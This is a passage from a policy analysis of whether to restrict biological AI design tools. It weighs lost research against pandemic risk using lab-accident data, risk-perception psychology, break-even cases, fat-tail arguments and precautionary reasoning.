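Luck is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because an average includes lucky discoveries along with failures. Shared credit is harder to deal with. Suppose a vaccine needed three discoveries and saved a million lives. If any one of the discoveries had been missing, none of those lives would have been saved, so advocates for each can claim the full million. Together the claims add up to three million, which is wrong, although each may be correct about what would have happened without that discovery.

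In practice, researchers could often have developed the vaccine another way, so an analyst should ask how much later it would have arrived. In published papers, teams usually report which tool they used but not how the work would have gone without it. Laboratories could run part of a project with a design tool and part without it, then record the time, cost and success rate of each. Even a few dozen such comparisons would help.

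Discoveries inevitably take a long time to reach patients, but analysts can track earlier signs, such as the number of candidate treatments entering clinical trials, and revise their estimates as treatments arrive. The advisory board also recommended regular reassessment, partly to check whether the promised benefits were appearing. Most biological AI tools are only a few years old, so early signs are nearly all the evidence available.

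Projects that scientists never begin leave no record. Funders and AI companies could at least keep anonymous records of refused, withdrawn and abandoned applications. A survey could reach people who never applied by asking biologists in general about plans they had dropped in the past year. The answers would be rough, since people forget and may exaggerate, but they would be better than counting these projects as zero.

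When none of this is possible, Greene and Casagrande suggest using the harm a disease would cause as an upper limit on the benefit of research aimed at it. That limit is about 26,000 deaths a year for viral haemorrhagic fevers and 1.6 million for pandemic flu, according to estimates by Madhav and colleagues. If a project's expected harm exceeds the limit, it outweighs the benefit even if the research succeeds completely. The method works best for obscure pathogens. For flu, the limit is so high that it would rule out very little, and a design tool useful against hundreds of diseases has no meaningful limit of this kind.

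### What makes risks hard to count

For accidents, there is a base rate (how often something has happened in the past) for the early steps that could lead to a pandemic. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on. These records help estimate how often workers become infected, but they provide very little evidence about how often an infection would become a pandemic.

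Better records could narrow the dispute over the first step fairly quickly. The United States had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008. At an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, they would have about 14 infections in five years. At 0.02%, they would have one or two. Complete reports would make it easy to tell these rates apart. The 14 laboratories that worked on airborne bird flu would provide far less information, because even at the higher rate they would together average one infection every 36 years.

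Existing reports of laboratory infections are not good enough for rigorous estimates. They do not separate laboratory-years by biosafety level, so Lipsitch and Inglesby had to divide level 3 infections by a total number of laboratory-years that included other levels. Many laboratories do not routinely test staff for unnoticed infections. Regular testing would protect the public and show how many infections the reports miss. Casagrande also wanted direct studies of human error, with at least as much investment as the nuclear, chemical and transport industries make in them. Near misses happen much more often than infections, so researchers could learn from them without waiting decades.

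There is no comparable source of data on deliberate attacks. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds a small but clear risk from laboratory accidents and a risk from biological weapons that is hard to quantify. Attackers also adapt. If a company publishes an estimate that one checkpoint stops 90% of them, some will look for a way around it, and the estimate will become wrong. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, likewise gives the unpredictability of hostile people as one reason misuse is harder to estimate than accidents. More data would improve estimates for particular steps, as the trials with novices did, but would not produce a stable yearly rate of attacks.

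Some of the evidence is secret. Fouchier said that his laboratory's security measures had passed Dutch and American inspections but that he could not disclose them in detail. Intelligence agencies have similar reasons not to discuss foreign programmes and failed plots. An independent panel with security clearance could examine this material, publish an estimated range and describe how it reached it. Outsiders would have to trust the panel, but they already have to trust officials who publish no estimate.

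Risk models can also be dangerous. To let outsiders check an estimate, an analyst has to show which steps of an attack are hardest, which safeguards work and what would overcome them, and that information could guide an attacker. Analysts can reduce the danger by publishing a model's structure and results while keeping the most sensitive inputs private, but critics then cannot test those inputs as they tested Fouchier's.

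### Who gains from producing a number

Advocates have little reason to pay for a careful estimate. A biologist who opposes a restriction can point to promising treatments, a supporter can describe a pandemic, and either argument may persuade officials without a calculation. An estimate could show that the treatments are few or that the restriction hardly reduces the risk. Even a favourable estimate rests on specific assumptions that opponents can attack.

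The people who do produce estimates often have a stake in the answer. Fouchier was defending his own experiments, and his funders included the NIH. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already called for a halt to such work. Each side chose assumptions that the other considered unreasonable. Fouchier described his assumptions as conservative, while Lipsitch and Inglesby said those assumptions were the opposite. Having a stake in the answer is a reason to let someone else choose the uncertain inputs, as Lipsitch and Inglesby recommended. It doesn't make a calculation wrong, though, and Fouchier's table of safeguards was useful because he knew the laboratory.

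Governments rarely have to estimate both benefits and risks before making these decisions. The United States paused gain-of-function funding about five months before it hired Gryphon to assess the research's risks and benefits. American agencies normally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation, but not of every funding condition or of a decision to do nothing. AI companies can also tighten or loosen their filters without publishing an estimate of either the benefits or the risks.

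This cause is easier to fix than the lack of data about attackers. A government could require an estimate of both research losses and risk reduction before it renews a restriction or rejects one its own advisers have recommended. The requirement should allow wide ranges and blank entries, because an agency that must give a single figure will tend to invent one. Analysts also need more than eight months to do the work, and critics need more than one month to respond.

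## Unseen benefits, dreaded disasters and errors of judgement

With estimates this rough, people deciding whether to restrict a tool rely heavily on intuition. Intuition is unreliable here because nobody can identify the two groups with the most at stake: patients who die because a tool goes unused, and people who stay alive because an epidemic never starts. Psychologists have found habits of judgement that lead people to overlook one group or the other, though later research has supported some of the best-known experiments more than others.

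### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that two qualities explained most of the ratings. The first was dread, which people felt most for hazards that were uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which was highest for new, poorly understood hazards with invisible effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts judged risk more by expected yearly deaths. In a comparison of 30 hazards, two of the three groups of ordinary people ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

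An epidemic designed with AI would be dreaded and unfamiliar, so people would probably want strict rules against it even if they expected a familiar hazard to kill just as many. This preference is partly reasonable, because epidemics really can kill many people at once.

Ignoring how likely a disaster is is harder to justify. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Sunstein argues that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to its probability. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tested this on law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago. According to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), they asked some students what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and others what they would pay to avoid a risk ten times as high. When the cancer was described vividly, the typical student offered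 no more to avoid the larger risk. In another experiment, the amount people would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock hardly depended on whether it was almost certain or had a 1% chance of happening.

A tenfold difference in probability can decide whether a restriction is worthwhile, as it did in the first invented example. Someone who reacts only to the thought of 10 million deaths would support the restriction at either probability. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, adds that terrorists understand this tendency and can cause fear out of proportion to the expected harm. Neglecting probability can also produce too little caution. Sunstein notes that people may treat a risk as nonexistent even when its chance of harming them over a lifetime is far from trivial.

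### Opportunity costs and forgone treatments

An opportunity cost is the value of whatever a choice rules out. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students to imagine buying a DVD for $14.99. 75% chose the DVD when the alternative was worded as not buying it, but 55% did when it was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. Both wordings describe the same alternative, so some students had evidently not thought about what else the money could buy. In a version with real money, a similar reminder raised the share who chose the cheaper of two mugs from 40% to 60%.

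*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments, with about 14,000 observations in total, and found that reminders do change choices, but by less than Frederick and colleagues had estimated. Excluding the original experiments, which were outliers, a reminder raised the odds of choosing the alternative by about a third. If people were evenly split without a reminder, about 57% would choose the alternative with one.

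People also neglect opportunity costs in public policy. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked members of the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities to act as policymakers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a health programme when reminded that the money could pay for other programmes. Reminders had no overall effect on private purchases, because they made younger participants less likely to buy and older ones more likely.

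The opportunity cost of restricting an AI tool may be even easier to miss, because the decision has no price. An official who signs a vetting rule sees a budget that lists staff and computers but not the treatments the rule will delay.

People also tend to put safety ahead of other aims. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, studied people who had said they were indifferent between a safer treatment and a cheaper one. Indifferent people should choose each about half the time, but members of the public picked the safer treatment in 92% of choices and experts did so in 84%. Tinghög, in *The psychology of opportunity costs*, says that decision-makers rarely consider other uses of resources when patient safety is involved. In debates about AI tools, people usually call the restriction "safety" and the lost treatments "research",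 although patients can die whether or not the tools are restricted.

### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, its victims can identify themselves, and reporters and legislators will ask who allowed it. Most patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug never find out. Alexander Schmidt, who led the US Food and Drug Administration, complained in 1974 that he could not find a single case in which Congress had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Regulators therefore have an incentive to delay, which is consistent with the high estimates of the harm slow drug approval did to patients but doesn't confirm them.

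The incentive can change when patients know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and officials sped up access in the following years. A restriction on a design tool is unlikely to provoke such a protest, because the treatment it delays has no name yet and may not even have been conceived.

Officials who decide whether to allow a biological AI tool would face much the same incentive as drug regulators. They may also get credit for acting against a frightening risk, even if the action does little to reduce it. AI companies, by contrast, hear from customers whose harmless questions their models refuse, and those customers can switch to a competitor. This may be one reason Anthropic loosened its biology filters within months. A company would face severe blame if people knew that its model had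 contributed to an attack, but investigators might never find out which tools the attacker used.

### Catastrophes that few people have experienced

Other habits of judgement make people too relaxed about rare disasters. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel a series of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others clicked buttons to see sample results from each gamble, for as long as they liked, before making a choice for real money. In one problem, which resembled the decision on a restriction, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, at a loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss was accepted by 64% of the students who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned by sampling.

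Most students stopped sampling early, typically after about 15 clicks. Across all the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. A scientific career is a small sample too. If laboratory work had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic somewhere in the world, the chance of a 40-year career without one would be

0.99^40 = 67%.

Most biologists could then truthfully say they had never seen it happen. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar gap between doctors, who have seen many children vaccinated without trouble, and parents who have just read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. In disputes over AI tools, working biologists more closely resemble the doctors, and readers of risk reports the parents.

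Critics of the experiment argued that the students had not misjudged the rare event but had seen it too seldom. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that this sampling error does not fully explain the effect. If the critics are right, telling biologists the odds should be enough to correct the mistake. But experience can override odds that people already know. When people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they preferred the certain loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they switched to the gamble. An official who renews a restriction every year and never sees an epidemic could lose patience with it in the same way.

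The rare outcomes in these experiments had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than most estimates of the yearly risk of a man-made pandemic. People may round a probability of 1 in 100,000 down to zero, even when they have read the odds.

Weber (2006) argues that the public worries less than scientists do about global warming because it does not provoke a gut reaction. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues more broadly that society neglects catastrophes so rare that people cannot learn from experience. Such disasters do not come readily to mind, people grow numb to deaths on a huge scale, and liability is a weak deterrent because no company could pay for the damage. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of what Slovic found for nuclear power. But he warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more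 likely. Restricting biological AI tools would do this if it slowed work on pandemic vaccines.

Both patterns could apply to engineered epidemics at different times. COVID-19 made a pandemic easy to imagine, but such memories fade. Sunstein cites evidence that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then steadily decline. Support for restrictions may likewise peak just after an outbreak and then decline until the next, even if the risk stays the same.

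### Large numbers and single patients

People also respond weakly to the number of deaths. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were. These medians imply a willingness to pay about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

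This tendency could lead people to overlook much of the danger from design tools. In Righetti's model, the ability to design viruses raises the chance of an epidemic only slightly but increases its expected toll from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. Someone who finds the two tolls equally horrifying will see little reason to treat design tools as a separate problem.

A single patient is easier to care about than a large number of patients. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people a chance to donate part of $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics gave $1.14. However, a 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no such difference, so the experiment is weaker evidence than campaigners tend to assume.

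The case for open tools probably gets more help from celebrated discoveries than from individual patients. The leaders of the AlphaFold project shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but if a limit on virus data had prevented an epidemic that year, nobody would have known who deserved the credit.

### Liking a tool and misjudging its risks

Research on how people judge technologies suggests that these errors can affect both sides of the comparison at once. People tend to see benefits as low when they see risks as high, and vice versa, even though actual risks and benefits should tend to rise together because governments usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity generally judged its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it did the reverse.

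Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether feelings cause this pattern. Fifty-four Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and cellular phones. Half the students had about five seconds per rating, which left little time to reason. For the average item, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions.) When the team calculated the correlation for each student instead, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

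Their second experiment told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read about the benefits of nuclear power judged its risks to be lower, although they had read nothing about risks. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause, because people might form one overall judgement and use it to rate both risks and benefits.

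An analyst has the same problem under either explanation, because the two estimates are not independent. Suppose that a restriction would actually lose 1,800 QALYs a year and save 3,000. A supporter of the tool doubles the loss and halves the saving, which makes the loss 2.4 times the saving. A critic makes the opposite errors and gets a ratio of 0.15. Each is wrong by only a factor of two on each estimate, but their ratios differ 16-fold and they reach opposite conclusions.

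### What recent surveys found

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, but the question covered every kind of misuse, not just biological weapons. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes another survey, in which people feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than cyberterrorism or climate change.

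People also expect AI to be useful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but want its development slowed, though not stopped. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. General attitudes to technology, business and government probably explain more of this gap than knowledge of virology does.

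Surveys of experts address the subject more directly but are no easier to use. The survey of national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite did not measure how much those experts thought AI raises the risk of a bioweapon, and forecasters' estimates for a large man-made outbreak differed 200-fold. These results neither confirm nor refute Wiener's prediction that experts worry more than the public, because the two groups answered different questions.

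Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. The question mentions a delay but not the people who would wait longer. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents that some new medicines would arrive later as a result. Persson and Tinghög found an effect of about eight percentage points for health programmes. If support fell by that much here, roughly 360 people in each half would usually be enough to detect it.

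### Interests, and what a bias does not prove

Some disagreements have more to do with interests than with errors of judgement. Restrictions directly hurt biologists, who lose time and have questions refused, and AI companies, which lose sales. Biosecurity organisations exist to reduce the risk, and they would find it harder to raise money if donors thought the risk was small. However, a large AI company may welcome rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot, and a virologist may want strict controls because an accident would infect laboratory staff first. Future patients and future victims of an epidemic have no organisation of their own, so they depend on advocates who also have other reasons to take part.

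People with an interest or a bias can still be right. A person who dreads pandemics may support a restriction that a careful calculation would also support, and a biologist who has never seen a serious accident may be right that a particular tool is harmless. The experiments measured average tendencies in groups, mostly with small or imaginary stakes. They do not show how far any of these biases shifts a real decision about an AI tool, or which side is further from the truth. An analyst who lowered every risk estimate to correct for dread, or raised every one to correct for inexperience, would be adding another guess to the estimate.

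### Checks an analyst can run

Changing how people make the comparison is more useful, and an analyst can start by describing both invisible groups in the same way. In the first invented example, at 30 QALYs per death, the restriction takes away the equivalent of 60 patients' lives a year and saves an expected 100 people from an epidemic. An analyst who tells the story of one patient should also tell the story of one epidemic victim. The analyst should also give the odds for both, since the loss to patients is 90% likely in any year and the epidemic is very unlikely with or without the restriction.

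Different people should estimate the benefits and the risks, without seeing each other's figures. Suppose again that every estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If one person who likes or dislikes the tool makes both estimates, the errors push the ratio in the same direction, so it is always wrong by a factor of four. If two people make independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors cancel half the time. Separating the estimates works only if the estimators do not favour the side they are measuring. Asking protein designers to estimate the benefits and biosecurity campaigners to estimate the risks would probably make both numbers too high. It would be better to have several people with different views estimate each side and to publish the full range of their estimates.

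Restating yearly probabilities over 50 years makes small risks harder to dismiss. In a 1978 study, Slovic and colleagues told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. Others learned that a lifetime of driving carried about a 1% chance of death and a one in three chance of a disabling injury. Only 10% of the first group said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39% of the second. For a yearly probability *p* that stays constant, the chance of at least one event in 50 years is

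1 − (1 − p)^50.

The median forecast of a 0.3% yearly chance of a large man-made outbreak implies a 14% chance over 50 years. The most worried quarter of forecasters gave yearly chances of 1% or more, which imply at least 39% over the same period, and the least worried quarter gave 0.005% or less, which implies no more than 0.25%. The relevant figure for a restriction is how much it lowers the risk, and converting only the total risk makes almost any restriction look attractive. Lowering the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 lowers the 50-year risk by about 1 in 2,000. The research loss has to cover the same period, so a loss of 1,800 QALYs a year becomes 90,000.

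The last check is to reverse the default. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). People who think a change in one direction would be bad should consider a change in the opposite direction, and if they reject that too, they should explain why the present position is the best one. For an open design tool, the analyst can ask people to imagine that it has been restricted for years and that someone now proposes to open it. Opening it would give patients 1,800 QALYs a year and raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000. Someone who would refuse to open the tool, but also opposes restricting it today, may simply prefer things as they are.

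There can be good reasons to decide differently about restricting an open tool and releasing a private one. Laboratories may have built their work around the open tool, which makes restricting it more disruptive than never having released it. Releasing a tool's weights is irreversible, which favours caution while they are still private.

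## Deciding when the probabilities are not known

Even an unbiased analyst may have no reliable probability for a catastrophe. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) distinguishes uncertainty, in which regulators can identify the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, in which they can identify neither. Decisions about biological design tools mostly involve uncertainty, because analysts can describe an engineered epidemic fairly well but their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of hundreds.

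The US government usually handles unknown probabilities with break-even analysis. The analyst calculates the value of the unknown input at which benefits would equal costs, then judges whether the real value is probably higher or lower. Under the 2003 federal guidance, which is in force again, agencies should do this when they can't reliably put a money value on important effects.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

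The two cases below use invented inputs, except for the death toll and the value of each death, which come from Righetti's model.

In case A, a narrow rule covers research worth $10 billion a year. It delays 10% of this research by half a year, at a loss of 5%, which is about what a six-month delay takes from a benefit that would have lasted ten years. Researchers abandon another 1%, but they manage to do 60% of the abandoned work with other tools. The yearly loss is

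(10% × 5% × $10 billion) + (1% × 40% × $10 billion) = $50 million + $40 million = $90 million.

An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, at $8.3 million per death, does about $21 trillion of harm. The rule is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of such an epidemic by at least

$90 million ÷ $21 trillion = about 4 in a million.

Suppose the tools add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability, and the rule blocks 35% of that. The gain is

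0.0005 × 0.35 × $21 trillion = about $3.7 billion a year,

or roughly 40 times the loss.

In case B, a broad rule covers research worth $500 billion a year. The same proportion of delay costs $2.5 billion. Researchers abandon 5% of the work and replace none of it, losing another $25 billion. Because attackers can easily find equivalent tools, the rule blocks only 5% of the added risk. The gain is about $0.5 billion, against a loss of $27.5 billion. To break even, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability by 0.13 percentage points. That is more than twice the whole risk the tools add, so the rule would fail even if it blocked all of that risk.

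Case B assumes that attackers can replace the tools and researchers can't, but the result does not depend on this assumption. If researchers could replace 95% of the abandoned work, the loss would still be $3.75 billion.

The next table starts from case A and changes its inputs to those of case B.

| Change to case A | Loss ($ billion a year) | Gain ($ billion a year) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
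| None | 0.09 | 3.7 | +3.6 |
| Research worth $500 billion | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| 5% abandoned, none replaced | 0.55 | 3.7 | +3.1 |
| Only 5% of the risk blocked | 0.09 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 5% abandoned, none replaced, and only 5% of the risk blocked | 0.55 | 0.5 | About zero |
| All of these (case B) | 27.5 | 0.5 | −27.0 |

The value of the research is the only input that reverses the answer when changed alone. The ratio of gain to loss is about 2,100 times as high in case A as in case B. The value of the research accounts for a factor of 50, the share of risk blocked for a factor of seven, and the share of research lost for a factor of about six. The delay hardly matters, since removing it would change neither answer.

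The answer in case A would change only if the tools added less than the break-even risk of about 0.0012% a year, which is 40 times lower than the assumed 0.05%. In case B, they would have to add more than 2.6% a year, about 50 times the assumed level. Errors that large are possible. The least worried quarter of forecasters put the yearly chance of any large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less. Someone who agrees with them should support the rule in case A only if the tools would raise that chance by at least about a quarter.

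### When a break-even value is more than a hunch

A break-even value is useful only if there is something to compare it with. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, suggests looking first for an upper or lower bound. For example, a property company that needs $800 a month in rent from each flat can buy flats without knowing what tenants will pay, as long as worse flats nearby rent for $900. In case B, the rule could remove at most the 0.05% of added risk, and that upper bound is low enough to reject the rule.

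If there are no bounds, Sunstein would look for a comparable effect that already has a value. For example, the value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for harms less serious than death. If there is no comparable effect, the analyst can still state which information is missing and what conditions would justify the rule. Sunstein acknowledges the objection that break-even analysis without any bounds is little more than a hunch.

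Agencies sometimes skip the comparison. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although on most reasonable assumptions the costs exceeded the quantified benefits by at least $200 million. It pointed to benefits it had not quantified, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, but it did not formally analyze how much these would have to be worth to justify the rule. An official who defends a restriction on grounds of national security, or a scientist who opposes it on grounds of academic freedom, should be willing to calculate how much that consideration would have to be worth to justify their position.

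Break-even analysis can also replace research. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes it unless it diverts attention and resources from measuring the benefits. For biological tools, the temptation to skip that measurement is strong, because calculating a break-even value takes an afternoon, while surveying biologists about the projects they have abandoned takes months.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

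Cases A and B both assume an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, but some epidemics could be far worse. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that such extremes can dominate the calculation. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers disasters so far outside experience that nobody knows the shape of their probability distribution. This uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would imply, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. The expected loss then depends on whether the probability falls faster than the damage grows.

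The power law for chemical and biological terrorism has a fat tail, so the expected toll depends heavily on the largest attack the analyst includes. Weitzman's model combines a fat tail with strong aversion to extreme losses, and the expected loss can then have no finite value. He called this result the dismal theorem, and because of it he put the burden of proof on economists who calculate expected values for climate policy without considering the tail.

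William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and losing all consumption counts as infinitely bad. A society that saw that loss as infinitely bad would give up almost everything it had to remove a minute chance of extinction, and no real society behaves like that. Critics also object that the theorem leaves out the cost of prevention. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later described the infinite result as an extreme case that is not believable in practice. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

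If each death has a finite value, the expected harm of an epidemic is also finite, because an epidemic can kill at most about eight billion people. At $8.3 million each, those deaths would amount to $66,000 trillion, though that figure is dubious because the value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals. If 1 in 10,000 epidemics led to extinction, as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's staged model, the expected harm of an epidemic would rise from $21 trillion to about $28 trillion, and neither answer would change. Case B would break even only if about 1.6% of such epidemics killed everyone.

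An analyst who also counts future generations gets a different answer. If extinction is 1,000 times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the gain from the rule in case B equals the loss when 1 in 60,000 epidemics would cause extinction. At 1 in 10,000, the gain is about six times the loss.

But extreme outcomes belong on both sides of the comparison. At 1 in 10,000, the rule in case B lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 2.5 in a billion. If the research it stops would have lowered that chance by 3 in a billion, perhaps through better vaccines, the rule makes extinction more likely. Anyone who justifies a restriction by the risk of extreme outcomes therefore also has to estimate how the lost research would have changed that risk.

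### Choosing by the worst case

A decision-maker who distrusts all these probabilities can try to do without them by following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Taken literally, maximin does not support the restriction in either case. The rule in case A leaves 65% of the added risk in place, so an engineered epidemic is possible with or without it, and the worst outcome is equally bad. People who argue from the worst case usually want to make it less likely, but that aim requires probabilities again. That aim would also support the restriction in case B, even if the research loss were ten times as large.

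Sunstein has defended maximin elsewhere, for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not mean giving up too much. Case A comes close to meeting these conditions, because less than 1% of the research covered by the rule would be lost. Case B does not, because the loss is equivalent to about 3,300 deaths a year at $8.3 million per death. The probabilities also may not be completely unknown in either case. Forecasters disagree widely, but hardly any would accept an estimate of 50% for the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic.

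Another way to give the worst outcomes priority is to judge a technology mainly by its effect on them. In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, Baum and Wilson (2013) argue that people who do or regulate bioengineering research should make preventing global catastrophe their top priority. Baum and Wilson note that bioengineering can reduce catastrophic risks as well as create them. An analyst who counts only catastrophes would therefore still have to consider delays to pandemic vaccines, though not delays to cancer drugs.

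This test is less favourable to restrictions than it seems. The rule prevents about 440 expected deaths a year in case A and about 60 in case B. Madhav and colleagues expect natural respiratory pandemics to cause 2.5 million deaths a year. The rule would therefore do more harm than good if the research it held back would have prevented more than one in 5,700 of those deaths in case A, or more than one in 40,000 in case B.

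### Precaution in both directions

Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. Governments adopted a weak form of the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this form, but it does not settle whether to restrict a biological AI tool, because people disagree about whether the restriction would be cost-effective.

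The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Nobody can show that an open design tool will never help an attacker, so a government that followed the strong form would restrict the tool. Sunstein and other critics object that it would also have to reject the restriction, because holding back vaccine research could lead to mass deaths too, and nobody can show that it won't. Applied consistently, the strong form forbids both action and inaction, and people who find it helpful are usually considering only one of the dangers.

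A government can avoid the contradiction by deciding in advance which harm it wants to prevent and how much it will give up to do so. It might restrict any tool that could help design a transmissible human virus, as long as the research loss stays below $1 billion a year. That policy would allow the rule in case A but not the one in case B. Someone still has to choose the limit, and break-even analysis is one of the few ways to defend the choice.

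### The value of waiting

Delaying a decision can be worthwhile if one option cannot be undone and more information is on the way. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new tool, with all numbers here invented for illustration. Publishing would bring research benefits of $1 billion a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the tool is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause expected harm of $6 billion a year, equivalent to a yearly chance of about 0.03% of the epidemic in cases A and B. A year of testing would show whether the tool is dangerous.

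| Choice | Expected value over ten years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4.0 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if the tool is safe | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Offer access through a website during the year of testing, then publish if the tool is safe or close the website if it is not | 1 − (0.1 × 6) + 8.1 = 8.5 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so an analyst who compared it only with never publishing would approve it. Waiting is worth twice as much because the developer can still keep the tool private if it proves dangerous. In this example, the website is worth slightly more than waiting, but it would be worth less if it gave researchers less than 60% of the benefit of open weights.

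Waiting helps only if the developer learns something. If the tests revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, the expected value would fall to $3.6 billion. But tests that never flagged a safe tool as dangerous would need only a 9% chance of detecting a dangerous one to justify the year's wait.

Some research losses are also irreversible, for example when a team loses its funding and breaks up. The value of waiting is therefore a reason to prefer restrictions that officials can lift and that leave research teams intact in the meantime. It gives little support to the rule in case B. Attackers in that case can already obtain equivalent tools, so a temporary restriction would preserve few options, and it would cost $27.5 billion a year.

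### Charging for the risk

Break-even analysis still requires an estimate of what the research is worth, which was the most influential input in the two cases. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes a way to avoid this estimate. Risk experts estimate only the expected harm from a project, convert it into money and add it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers then compare scientific promise with cost, as they already do. If a $1 million project carries $3 million of expected harm, it has to look as promising as other projects that cost $4 million.

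One way to price the risk of laboratory accidents is to make laboratories liable even when nobody was negligent, and to require them to buy insurance. Insurers lose money if they set premiums too low, and they can charge less to laboratories with better safety equipment. At present, other people often pay for the damage. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007 because of badly maintained drains, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, and the government, farmers and shoppers bore the costs.

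Insurance works poorly for deliberate misuse, because it would be hard to prove in court that an attacker had relied on a particular paper or tool. For that risk, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a public body estimate the harm and collect a charge in advance. Such a body would be more exposed to political pressure than an insurer. Either system could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, so Farquhar and colleagues also suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report.

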